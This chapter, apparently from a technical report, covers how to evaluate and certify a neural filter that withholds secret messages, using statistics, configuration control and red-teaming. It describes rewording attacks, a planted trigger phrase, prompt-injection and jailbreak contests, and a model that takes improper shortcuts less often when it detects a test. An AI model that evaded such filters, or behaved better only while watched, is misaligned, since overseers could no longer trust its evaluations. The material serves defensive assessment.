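Testers should compare the scores directly rather than ask another AI model whether two answers agree. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), an AI judge gave inconsistent labels to five identical responses for nine of 154 prompts.

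None of this makes the network easier to analyse. Replaying a mistake repeats the same billions of multiplications and still gives no reason that a person can check. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition. Their proof shows that the batch and other traffic do not affect the answer, but an evaluator needs other evidence to judge whether the answer is right.

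### Limiting retries

Repeatability does close off one simple attack. Suppose that the developers leave random sampling on, and the filter releases a particular protected message with probability 0.5% per try. The chance that it gets out at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*.

For 100 tries, this chance is 39%. The attacker in the specimen claim can send 20 messages a day, so 100 tries take five working days. Over the 20 working days that the claim allows, the chance rises to 87%.

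A filter that always gives the same output for the same input will withhold every identical copy of a message it has withheld once, but a sender can still edit the message. A message with ten places where either of two words would do has 1,024 versions (2¹⁰). If the filter wrongly releases 0.5% of them, about five versions will get through, and a sender who tries 100 at random has about a 40% chance of finding one. A sender who learns from each refusal may need far fewer tries.

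The guard therefore also has to limit retries, which conventional code can do. The code should count all of a sender's withheld messages without trying to identify which ones contain the same secret, because recognising a reworded secret is the filter's function. Once a sender reaches the limit, a reviewer reads everything else that person sends until the count resets.

Honest staff will reach the limit too. Suppose the organisation has 500 staff, and the 79 messages that the guard stops each day fall on them at random. Each person would have about three messages stopped in a month of 20 working days, so a limit of three a month would send more than half the staff to the reviewers. A limit of three a week would send about one person in 20 each week. It would also give an attacker 12 tries over four weeks and, at 0.5% per try, a 6% chance of succeeding at least once.

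### Configuration management for a model

Class A1 of the Orange Book has detailed rules for tracking versions, and most of them have a workable counterpart for a model. Many of the counterparts use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically make a different file with the same hash.

| What the Department of Defense required at A1 | Counterpart for the example filter |
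|---|---|
| Control of changes to all security-relevant hardware, firmware, software, design documents and tests | A signed list with hashes of the weights, the prompt, the decoding settings and threshold, the software, the training data, the training record and the tests, together with the exact GPU model, driver and firmware |
| Tools that generate a new version from source code | Scripts that repeat the training from the recorded data, starting weights and seeds |
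| Tools that compare a new version with the old one | Hashes to show which items changed, and a run of both versions on the same messages to show which answers changed |
| Technical, physical and procedural protection of master copies | Signed copies kept offline, with two people needed to approve a change |
| Proof that each site received exactly what the master copies specify | A hash check on delivery and at every start; the guard withholds everything if the check fails |

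The Department of Defense also required a way to check periodically that the hardware at each site was working correctly. Hashes cannot detect a failing processor, but the guard can check for one by running a fixed set of messages every morning and comparing the scores, bit for bit, with those the laboratory recorded. Patel recommends that every certified device have a command that shows its administrator whether it is still in the evaluated configuration, and the hashes and the test messages together would provide one.

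Reproducing a training run is harder than recompiling source code, but it is possible on a small scale. LMSYS reported that two separate training runs of an eight-billion-parameter model produced identical curves. If the organisation adapts an existing model to its own messages, an evaluator could ask it to repeat the adaptation and check that the resulting weights have the same hash.

### When the weights come from outside

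Few organisations can train a capable language model from scratch, so the filter's developers would probably start with weights from a supplier. A signature and a hash can show that the file on the guard is the one the supplier published, but not how the supplier made it.

The supplier may hand over a training record, but nobody else can confirm that it is complete without repeating the training, which would require all the data and a very large amount of computing. So even if the developers keep perfect records of the last stage of training, they can't show what text the model learned from, whether that text included the messages in a public test, or whether someone planted a hidden trigger in the weights.

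Vendors face a similar problem when they have to explain where the randomness in their encryption keys comes from. Patel notes that the source is often inside a chip from another company that will not document it. Vendors can at least measure the chip's raw output. The evaluator can test the filter's answers, but testing is unlikely to find behaviour that somebody designed to appear only in response to a secret phrase. The organisation should tell the accrediting official plainly that the origin of the weights is an unverified assumption.

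### Why a retrained model has no readable difference

Changes to certified products are handled through a procedure called assurance continuity. The developer describes what has changed since the evaluation, and the scheme may extend the certificate if the change is minor. A major change needs a new evaluation. Patel notes that the procedure is slower than attackers, so an operator often has to choose between installing an uncertified security patch and running certified code with a known flaw.

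The procedure assumes that a reviewer can read the difference between two versions. If a programmer changes ten lines that format a date, the reviewer can see those lines, trace everything that uses them and conclude that the access checks work as before.

Retraining leaves nothing like this to read. In ordinary training, each step adjusts each weight *w* by a small amount:

*w* → *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*,

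where *L* measures the model's error on the current examples and *η* sets the size of the step. Nearly every weight contributes a little to the error, so nearly every weight moves. If the developers add 200 examples about submarine cables, the new weights will also affect messages about fuel. Some methods train only a small add-on and leave the original weights alone. The changed file is then much smaller, but every message still passes through it.

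Developers can instead compare behaviour by running the old and new versions on the same 10,000 messages and having people read every message on which the decision changed. This works much better when outputs are repeatable. If verdicts flipped at random as often as *The Coin Flip Judge?* found at temperature 0, between 280 and 790 decisions would differ by chance alone. The comparison cannot reveal changes on messages outside the 10,000.

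### Which changes require which tests

A piece of evidence stays valid if nothing it depends on has changed. It can also survive a change if the developers can show that the new version never releases a message the old one would have withheld. Suppose that the filter releases message *x* when its release score *s*(*x*) is at least *t*, and the organisation raises the threshold to *t′*. Then

{*x* : *s*(*x*) ≥ *t′*} ⊆ {*x* : *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*},

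so the miss rate cannot rise. Only the rate of needless withholding needs measuring again. The table applies the same reasoning to other changes.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Weights, prompt or decoding method | Everything in the claim, with fresh test messages and new attacks |
| A new version of the classification guide | Everything, after reviewers have relabelled the test messages |
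| GPU, driver, serving software or number format | Replay all the stored tests; if any score differs, measure the miss rate again and repeat the attacks that came closest to succeeding |
| Threshold moved towards "release", or a looser retry limit | The miss rate and resistance to attack |
| Threshold moved towards "withhold", or a new rule in conventional code that can only withhold | The new rule, if there is one, and needless withholding |
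| Software with no effect on the release path, such as a statistics page | The hashes, and the separation between that software and the filter |

The third row makes it easier to decide about security patches. If a new driver leaves every stored score identical, the organisation has good evidence that it can install the patch and keep its test results, but no proof for messages outside the stored tests.

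The rule also suggests how to respond when somebody finds a secret that gets through. At A1, developers had to correct every flaw, then test again to show that the correction worked and had introduced no new flaws. Retraining the filter might fix the reported message, but it could also change decisions about other messages, so the whole filter would need evaluating again. A conventional rule that withholds messages containing a certain phrase takes minutes to write and cannot release a message that would otherwise be withheld. The organisation can add it the same day and retrain later, when it has time for a full evaluation.

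### Keeping the evidence current

A filter may change several times a year, and its evidence may include hundreds of items, so people will need software to apply a rule like this. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes attaching tags to each part of a safety argument and turning each piece of evidence into a measurement or a logical formula. After a change, a query highlights evidence that is no longer valid. The paper uses the example of an emergency braking system for a driverless factory vehicle. For the filter, the tags could be the hashes in the signed list. When a prompt changed, the software would then automatically mark every test result that used the old one as out of date.

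The tags help only if they record what the evidence depends on. Anisetti, Ardagna and Bena argue in *Continuous Certification of Non-Functional Properties Across System Changes* that existing schemes plan recertification badly because they rely on fixed models of systems that keep changing. In *Evidence-Centric Certification Maintenance for Learning-Enabled Systems Under Continuous Change*, Lopez-Flores and Muñoz similarly criticize certificates based on evidence from a single moment, and set out which concrete evidence would meet each legal and technical requirement.

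European standards-makers have gone further and treat change as normal. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes ETSI TS 104 008, a specification under which software repeatedly measures a live AI system and collects the evidence automatically. This suits systems whose mistakes can be reversed, but a filter's wrongful release is permanent, so the organisation cannot put a retrained model into service and wait for the next measurement to find out whether it is worse. It can run the new version on a copy of the live traffic while the approved version makes the decisions, and switch only after the new version has passed the tests in the table. Recurring measurement can then continue as part of monitoring in service.

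## How many test cases are enough

The specimen claim promises a miss rate below 1 in 14,600 with 95% confidence. To test it, a laboratory needs messages that must be withheld, and it has to pick them independently and at random from the traffic the claim covers. If the filter's true miss rate is *p*, it withholds any one of these messages with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The laboratory wants a filter that only just breaks the claim to have at most one chance in 20 of a perfect score:

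(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*. At 1 in 14,600, the filter has to withhold about 43,700 messages without a miss, and the example network takes three years to produce that many.

The laboratory can allow one miss if it tests more messages. It then adds the probability of exactly one miss:

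(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) ≤ 0.05,

which gives about 69,300 messages. The last row of the table shows the rate at which the organisation would have a 99% chance of a year without any wrongful release.

| Target miss rate | Messages needed with no miss | Messages needed with one miss allowed | Time the network takes to produce the no-miss set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 7.5 days |
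| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,740 | 75 days |
| 1 in 14,600 | About 43,700 | About 69,300 | 3 years |
| 1 in 1.5 million | About 4.5 million | About 7.1 million | 308 years |

Only messages that must be withheld count towards these totals. A vendor might truthfully report that its filter released no secrets in a test on 43,700 messages of ordinary traffic, but only about 874 of those messages would have been secrets. That result supports a claim that the filter misses at most about 1 in 290 secrets.

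Good filters also often fail the test. A filter with half the target miss rate has only a 22% chance of missing nothing in 43,700 messages. For a 90% chance, a filter would need a miss rate of about 1 in 415,000, which is 28 times better than the target. If the test is lengthened to 69,300 messages and allows one miss, a filter ten times better than the target passes 92% of the time, compared with 74% on the shorter test. But the laboratory has to choose between the two tests before it starts. If it plans for no misses, sees one and then extends the test to 69,300 messages, a filter exactly at the target rate passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

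### The cost of the answer key

For aircraft software, the same arithmetic gives impossibly long test times. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would have to run for about 1.1 million years before its first expected failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would need 114 years. They also examined reliability growth models, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

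The filter's target is much easier than the aircraft target. One wrongful release a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. They also found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly in a test. At a tenth of a second per test, a system with one input a month could demonstrate the aircraft target in 16 days. The filter is this kind of system. Even at its full ten seconds per message, one machine could process 43,700 messages in five days.

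Deciding what the right answers are takes the most work. Butler and Finelli warned that testers must judge every output, which often takes much longer than producing it. To find 43,700 secrets in ordinary traffic, reviewers would have to read about 2.2 million messages, and the specimen claim requires three reviewers for each. At two minutes per reading, that is about 219,000 hours, or 121 person-years. Statistical evidence for a claim this strict can therefore take more labor than a formal proof. The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, and LOCK's entire software development took 117.

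The organisation could save most of this work by using messages that its existing guard and reviewers have already stopped, since those are already labelled. But the set would contain none of the secrets that the guard and reviewers missed, which are the ones a new filter most needs to be tested on.

### What a perfect score says about next year

A 95% confidence level does not mean that a filter with a perfect score has a 95% chance of meeting the claim. To calculate that chance, an assessor needs Bayesian inference, which uses the test results to update a *prior*, a distribution of belief about the miss rate before the test.

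Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what an assessor with no prior knowledge should conclude from a perfect record. If a system has run for time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for a given number of hours without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without one. The same reasoning applies to messages. A filter that has withheld 43,700 secrets without a miss has a 75% chance of withholding all of the next year's 14,600, and a 50% chance of getting through the next three years without a miss.

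An assessor who wants to conclude more than this has to believe more at the start. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins. A developer's good reputation gives little support for such a belief. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, the same kind of reasoning gives it a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding again. A developer whose first five filters all met their targets would have a six in seven chance with the next one, provided it is the same kind of product. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

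The laboratory has to test two filters together, which takes as many messages as testing a single filter to the same standard. If each filter missed one secret in 120 and they failed independently, both would miss the same one only once in 14,400, and the laboratory could test each on about 360 messages and multiply the results. But Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written programs failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for every program. Suppose one secret in 60 is difficult, and each filter misses half of the difficult ones and none of the others. Each filter still misses one in 120, so separate tests would give the same results, but both miss the same secret once in 240. The organisation would then have 61 wrongful releases a year instead of one.

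### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor often has useful earlier evidence but can't justify a complete prior from it. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the method then updates every prior consistent with those beliefs using the test results, and reports the worst answer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) says the purpose is to support the most pessimistic claims that the evidence allows.

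Suppose that results from an earlier version, together with an analysis of the design, make the assessor 90% confident that the filter's miss rate is no worse than 1 in 146,000, ten times better than the target. The assessor has no view about the other 10%. The worst prior consistent with this puts 90% of the belief at exactly *ε* = 1/146,000 and the remaining 10% just above *p* = 1/14,600, where a filter that breaks the claim is hardest to tell from one that meets it. After *n* messages without a miss, the probability that the filter meets the claim is at least

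0.9(1 − *ε*)^*n* ÷ [0.9(1 − *ε*)^*n* + 0.1(1 − *p*)^*n*].

With *n* = 12,100, this is 0.828 ÷ (0.828 + 0.044), or 95%. The earlier evidence has reduced the test from three years' worth of secrets to ten months' worth. Weaker evidence saves much less:

| Confidence before the test that the miss rate is at most 1 in 146,000 | Messages needed, with no miss, for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
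| 90% | About 12,100 |
| 80% | About 25,300 |
| 50% | About 47,800 |

An assessor who starts at 50% needs more messages than the simple formula requires, because the worst case places all the remaining doubt just above the target. Even so, the method makes the assessor's starting beliefs visible, so other people can challenge them. They should challenge the 90% in particular, because justifying it by testing alone would take about 336,000 messages. In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observed that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong, and that human wickedness is not the explanation.

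### Tests that repeat one another

All these calculations assume that the test set resembles real traffic, has correct labels and contains independent messages. Independence is easy to lose. Suppose a laboratory has only 4,000 genuine secrets and produces 11 versions of each by changing names, dates and wording. If the filter treats all the versions of a message alike, the laboratory has effectively run only 4,000 tests. A perfect score then supports a miss rate of about 1 in 1,300, or 11 wrongful releases a year.

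Duplicate tests can even make good results lower an assessor's confidence in the filter. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who has weak earlier evidence and allows for correlated tests may become more doubtful with every success. As a simplified example, suppose the assessor thinks two explanations equally likely: a good filter that misses 1 in 146,000, with independent tests, or a poor filter that misses 1 in 1,000, with tests that in effect repeat a single test. The good filter has a 74% chance of a perfect score on 43,700 messages, while the poor one has a 99.9% chance because it only has to pass once. A perfect score therefore raises the assessor's belief in the poor filter from 50% to 57%.

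A laboratory can check whether its test messages are independent by grouping them by author, subject and source document, then seeing whether the filter's scores vary much less within groups than between them. If they do, the laboratory should count groups instead of messages. It can avoid most of this dependence by picking messages at random from a long period instead of taking everything from a few busy weeks.

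### Artificial messages and changing traffic

Real secrets are scarce, so developers may ask a language model to write thousands more. The test then measures how well the filter handles that model's writing. Littlewood and Strigini argue that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. They note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert results between environments. Suppose one real secret in ten is of a kind the language model never writes, such as a hurried note full of local abbreviations, and the filter wrongly releases one in 100 of those. If it handles about 15,000 real secrets a year, it could withhold every artificial one in the test and still wrongly release about 15 real ones.

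One check is to train a simple program to distinguish the artificial messages from real ones. If it succeeds easily, the two sets differ in ways that may matter to the filter. The laboratory can also test the filter on a smaller set of real secrets, but this is weak evidence. A perfect score on 300 real messages supports only the claim that the filter misses no more than about 1 in 100, however many artificial messages it has withheld.

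Real messages also go out of date, and if the laboratory takes three years to collect enough secrets, the oldest will be three years old. If a new operation then accounts for one secret in 20, and the filter misses one in 50 of those, the organisation has another 15 wrongful releases a year. It will usually notice changes in the traffic, such as unfamiliar words, new groups of correspondents or a shift in the filter's scores, before it notices the misses. Misses are too rare to serve as a warning. If reviewers checked 100 of the roughly 1,900 messages released each day, they would read fewer than one of those 15 in an average year.

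### Wrong labels

If 1% of the labels in the test set are wrong, about 437 of the 43,700 messages are actually harmless. A perfect filter would release all of them and appear to miss 437 harmful messages in a test that allows no misses. Label errors therefore show up as many apparent misses that reviewers consider harmless on a second look. The laboratory can send each one to a panel, but the panel has to be extremely accurate. If it upholds one in 100 of the wrong labels, four or five false misses remain and the perfect filter still fails.

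The problem is worse if reviewers mislabel 1% of the messages they read. They have to read about 2.14 million harmless messages to find the 43,700 secrets, so they would mark about 21,400 harmless messages as secret, and these would make up a third of the test set. They would also mark about 437 secrets as harmless and leave them out of the test. These are likely to be the subtle cases that are also hard for the filter, and rechecking the filter's apparent misses would not recover them. Lawyers disagreed on 17% of the paragraphs in the experiment by Baron and colleagues, so a 1% error rate would be very good.

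### Messages the model has seen before

The organisation's archive is the obvious source for both training and testing. Even if the developers divide it carefully, a reply in the training set may quote a message from the test set in full. The filter may then withhold the test message because it has memorised the text, without having learned to recognise the secret. If the filter does clearly better on old messages than on similar ones written after its training ended, that is a sign of this problem.

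Developers can also fit a filter to a test without training on it, by submitting one version after another. If they submit ten versions, each exactly at the target miss rate, and the laboratory uses a fresh test set each time, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. If the laboratory reuses one test set, they also learn which messages to fix.

Any change to the weights therefore requires new test messages, and the network takes three years to produce 43,700 secrets. An organisation that required the full test for every version could retrain its filter only about once every three years. It could shorten the new test by using conservative Bayesian inference with the old version's results as prior evidence, but it would need a reason to believe that the two versions behave alike, and comparing their weights does not provide one.

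### Models that recognise a test

A capable enough model may behave differently when it suspects that someone is testing it. For example, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by taking an improper shortcut. It took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If tests mislead, overseers depend more on monitoring a model in use. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on the institute's pre-deployment testing, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor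 are weakening.

The example filter has fewer clues that it is being tested than an agent working through a long task, because it reads one message at a time. An old date, a fictional ship or the tidy prose of an artificial message could still be a clue. The laboratory can add or remove such details and compare the scores, but only for clues that somebody thinks of. A better method is to let the filter judge live traffic before it has any power to release messages, and to choose the test messages afterwards, so that they are no different from the others when the filter judges them.

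### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have tried to estimate very low failure rates without waiting for enough failures. *Importance sampling* makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Let *D*(*x*) be the probability of message *x* in normal traffic, and *Q*(*x*) its probability in a new source designed to produce more failures. The failure rate in normal traffic equals the average, over messages from *Q*, of

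[*D*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*)] × [1 if the filter fails on *x*, 0 if it does not].

If a message is 1,000 times more common in the new source than in normal traffic, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a small language model ranks a particular token highest. They used models with one, two and four layers and drew inputs from eight artificial sources of text, such as random hexadecimal characters and strings of Spanish words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion samples from each source to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of the events even once.

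Wu and Hilton compared two importance sampling methods with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. The best extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's internal values just before it produces an output, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different records as if the parts were independent. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find actual inputs that cause the failure, which extrapolation can do without. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

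*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) later found both approaches less dependable on the same models. It reports that importance sampling often finds no failures among the rarest events and so estimates their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

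Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹, for example, it could find the tenth of internal states that come closest to the failure, then the closest tenth of those, and so on for nine steps. Its estimates centred more closely on the truth than those of Quadratic Logit Decomposition but were more scattered. It did better on the one- and four-layer models, and about equally well on the two-layer model, when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, because its estimates tend to be too high. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for an official deciding whether to trust a release filter, so Quadratic Logit Decomposition may be the better choice even though it is less accurate.

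Wu and Hilton consider single-token outputs an unrealistic limitation, since the behaviour people worry about usually takes many tokens. Single-token outputs suit a filter that answers only "release" or "withhold". However, the input distribution *D*(*x*) is hard to specify, because nobody can state the probability of each possible secret message in real traffic. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model as the source of inputs, but for the filter this would mean relying on artificial messages again. The models in these experiments were also far smaller than any that could judge whether a note about fuel reveals a ship's position.

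### Forecasting from near misses

A larger model's near misses also carry information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each test query would produce a harmful output, even if it did not produce one during the test. They then used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the worst case among many more queries. The procedure has three steps:

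1. Convert each probability *P* to a score, −ln(−ln *P*).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a score that high is.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 secrets, one in 100 has a release probability *P* of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a release probability of at least 1%. From the first level to the second, −ln *P* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third each time the number of secrets grows tenfold, one secret in 10,000 will have a release probability of at least about 5%, and one in 100,000 at least about 13%. A filter that releases a message only when that probability exceeds 50% would then release about one secret in 47 million.

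If the worst message in the test had a release probability of 2% instead of 1%, the forecast miss rate would be about 40 times higher, at 1 in 1.1 million. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set, because they depend on only ten queries.

The experiments used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000, mostly for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. The forecast most relevant to the filter is how many queries would exceed a fixed threshold, because that corresponds to a miss rate. It was off by a factor of about six or seven on average. If the method forecast a miss rate of 1 in 14,600, with an error of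 that size the true rate could be anywhere from one wrongful release every six years to six or seven a year.

Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries and live queries come from the same source, and did not study people who adapt their queries to the model. Their method can help reject a filter, because a rising trend in near misses can warn of failures that don't show up in a perfect score, but it is not precise enough to establish the specimen claim.

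### What sampling can replace

Class B3 of the Orange Book requires reasonable confidence that few flaws remain, and leaves that to the testing team's judgement. For ordinary traffic, sampling can replace this judgement with a measured limit on the miss rate, which a second laboratory can check. It cannot replace the demand for complete analysis, because the miss rate is an average:

miss rate = Σ *T*(*x*) × [1 if the filter releases *x*, 0 if it withholds *x*],

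where the sum covers all messages that must stay, and *T*(*x*) is the share of them that read exactly *x*. A message that honest staff almost never write contributes almost nothing to this sum, whatever the filter does with it.

Suppose a certain odd phrase makes the filter release any message that contains it, and the phrase occurs by chance in one secret in a billion. The phrase adds one billionth to the miss rate, and a test on 43,700 secrets has about a 0.004% chance of including it. But a staff member who knows the phrase can get a secret out every time by adding it to the message. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) accordingly lists probabilistic testing and testing by adversarial attack as separate methods.

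## What red-teaming can show

Sampling cannot show how well the filter will work against staff who look for wording that gets through. The organisation therefore also needs red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the filter fail. Security evaluators call this penetration testing and required it long before anyone proposed a neural filter.

### The Orange Book's penetration test

The Department of Defense published guidelines on how much testing its evaluators carried out in each division.

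| Division | Smallest team | Tests of the team's own design | Duration | Hands-on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 people | At least 5 | 1 to 3 months | At least 20 hours in all |
| B | 3 people | At least 15 | 2 to 4 months | At least 30 hours each |
| A | 3 people | At least 25 | 3 to 6 months | At least 50 hours each |

A Division A team could finish its testing with 150 hours at the machine because its members already understood the system. They had taken the developer's course on its internals and could read its programming languages, and at least two of them had completed a security test on another product. They also knew the "flaw hypothesis" method, in which testers study the design and code, list likely flaws, and check each one. Twenty-five tests can reveal a great deal when each one checks a flaw the testers suspected from reading the code.

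Testers can examine the guard's conventional code in this way. But reading the model's weights gives them almost no suspicions to follow up, so they have to look for weak points by sending messages and watching the results. The attacker in the specimen claim, who can send 20 messages a day, could send 25 in little more than a day.

### Grading an insider's attack

Under the Common Criteria (2022), evaluators score an attack by adding up points for the time, technical skill, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it that the attack requires. If a successful attack scores 9 or less, the product fails at every assurance level. It fails at EAL4 and above if the score is 10 to 13, at EAL5 and above if it is 14 to 19, and at EAL6 and EAL7 if it is 20 to 24. A product with a known weakness can still pass at any level if exploiting the weakness scores 25 or more.

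The evaluators' manual describes an attack on a system whose users choose passcodes of four to six digits. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, but the count resets every five minutes, so an attacker can make 60 guesses an hour without being locked out. Finding a four-digit code takes about 42 hours on average. The manual scores this attack at 1 point, which shows that a retry limit that sounds strict can provide very little protection.

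The same method can grade an insider who tries to get one message past the example filter. Suppose the guard withholds 60 attempts before the insider finds a wording that works.

| Factor | With no limit on retries | With a limit of three withheld messages a week |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three days: 1 | 20 weeks: 15 |
| Skill | Familiar with such filters: 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | The classification guide, which outsiders do not have: 3 | 3 |
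| Access | Several days, with each attempt on record: 4 | More than a month: 10 |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer: 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11: fails at EAL4 and above | 31: passes at every level |

The model is identical in both columns. A few lines of conventional code account for the extra 20 points.

That advantage is easily lost. Five colleagues working together would collect their 60 refusals in four weeks, which lowers the score to 14. An expert could also prepare for a month on a similar model outside the organisation and use the guard only on the last day. With specialised software, that attack scores 18 however strict the retry limit is, so the filter fails at EAL5 and above.

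The points are a convention. The manual says they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. For one kind of hardware, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it once somebody has published instructions. Evaluators of a filter should do the same. Finding a wording that gets past the filter may take months, but a colleague who receives it can use it the same afternoon, and a limit on refused messages does not slow down a sender whose first message gets through.

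The choice of attacker also determines how much evaluators test. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, explains that they need not test for weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit. A vendor who describes the insider as unskilled therefore gets a shorter and easier test.

### What large exercises have found

Most large red-team exercises have targeted the safeguards on commercial AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which participants tried to make AI agents break stated policies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest in which each participant controlled part of an email, file or web page that an agent would read. To win, the participant generally had to make the agent do something harmful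 and hide it from its user. The example filter is in a similar position, because the attacker writes the text it reads.

Other exercises looked for a universal bypass, a single method that works on most or all forbidden requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes bounties Anthropic offered for one that would defeat its neural filters, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers attacks on four models by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, using an automated toolkit. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

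| Exercise | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 people; about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models | Over 62,000 policy violations |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 people; 271,588 attempts on 13 models | 8,648 successes, with at least some against every model |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | About 4,720 hours | The filters held against universal bypasses |
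| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Several hundred thousand automated prompts on four models | Hundreds of reliable bypasses on the two weakest models; no universal bypass on the two strongest |
| The Decoder | Six hours | One bypass that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test |

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5% against the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. The share of scenarios beaten is the more useful figure for a release filter, because an insider needs only one success.

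Defences do worse when testers can adapt to them. In the 2025 competition, a single query produced violations on 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours, and ten queries brought most models close to 100%. FAR.AI found that for some models an expert who learned from what worked could find about ten times as many universal bypasses. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which adaptive attackers easily got past defences whose reported attack success rate was zero.

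UK AISI reports that Anthropic's filters withstood over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming with only one fully successful attack, but that AISI's own automated attack later succeeded when its only feedback was whether the filter had blocked each input. The insider in the specimen claim gets the same feedback, which is another reason for the guard to limit how many refusals one sender can receive.

The 2026 contest also shows that attackers can realistically prepare on a different model from the one they target. Attacks that beat the most resistant model worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the less resistant models, worked on the most resistant one. An expert who practises on a very resistant public model may therefore have a good chance against a filter built on a less resistant one.

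Individual skill mattered a lot. The researchers identified five attack templates that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes. One of them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Four of the templates each came from a single participant, and a smaller contest without those four people might have made the models look much safer.

### Why "found and fixed" means less for a model

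When a tester finds that a program skips a permission check, a programmer can add the check, read all the code that depends on it and confirm that the attack now fails. The repair often removes a whole class of attacks. When a tester finds a message that a neural filter misclassifies, retraining shifts the boundary between what the filter releases and what it withholds, but nobody can read that boundary to see what else has changed.

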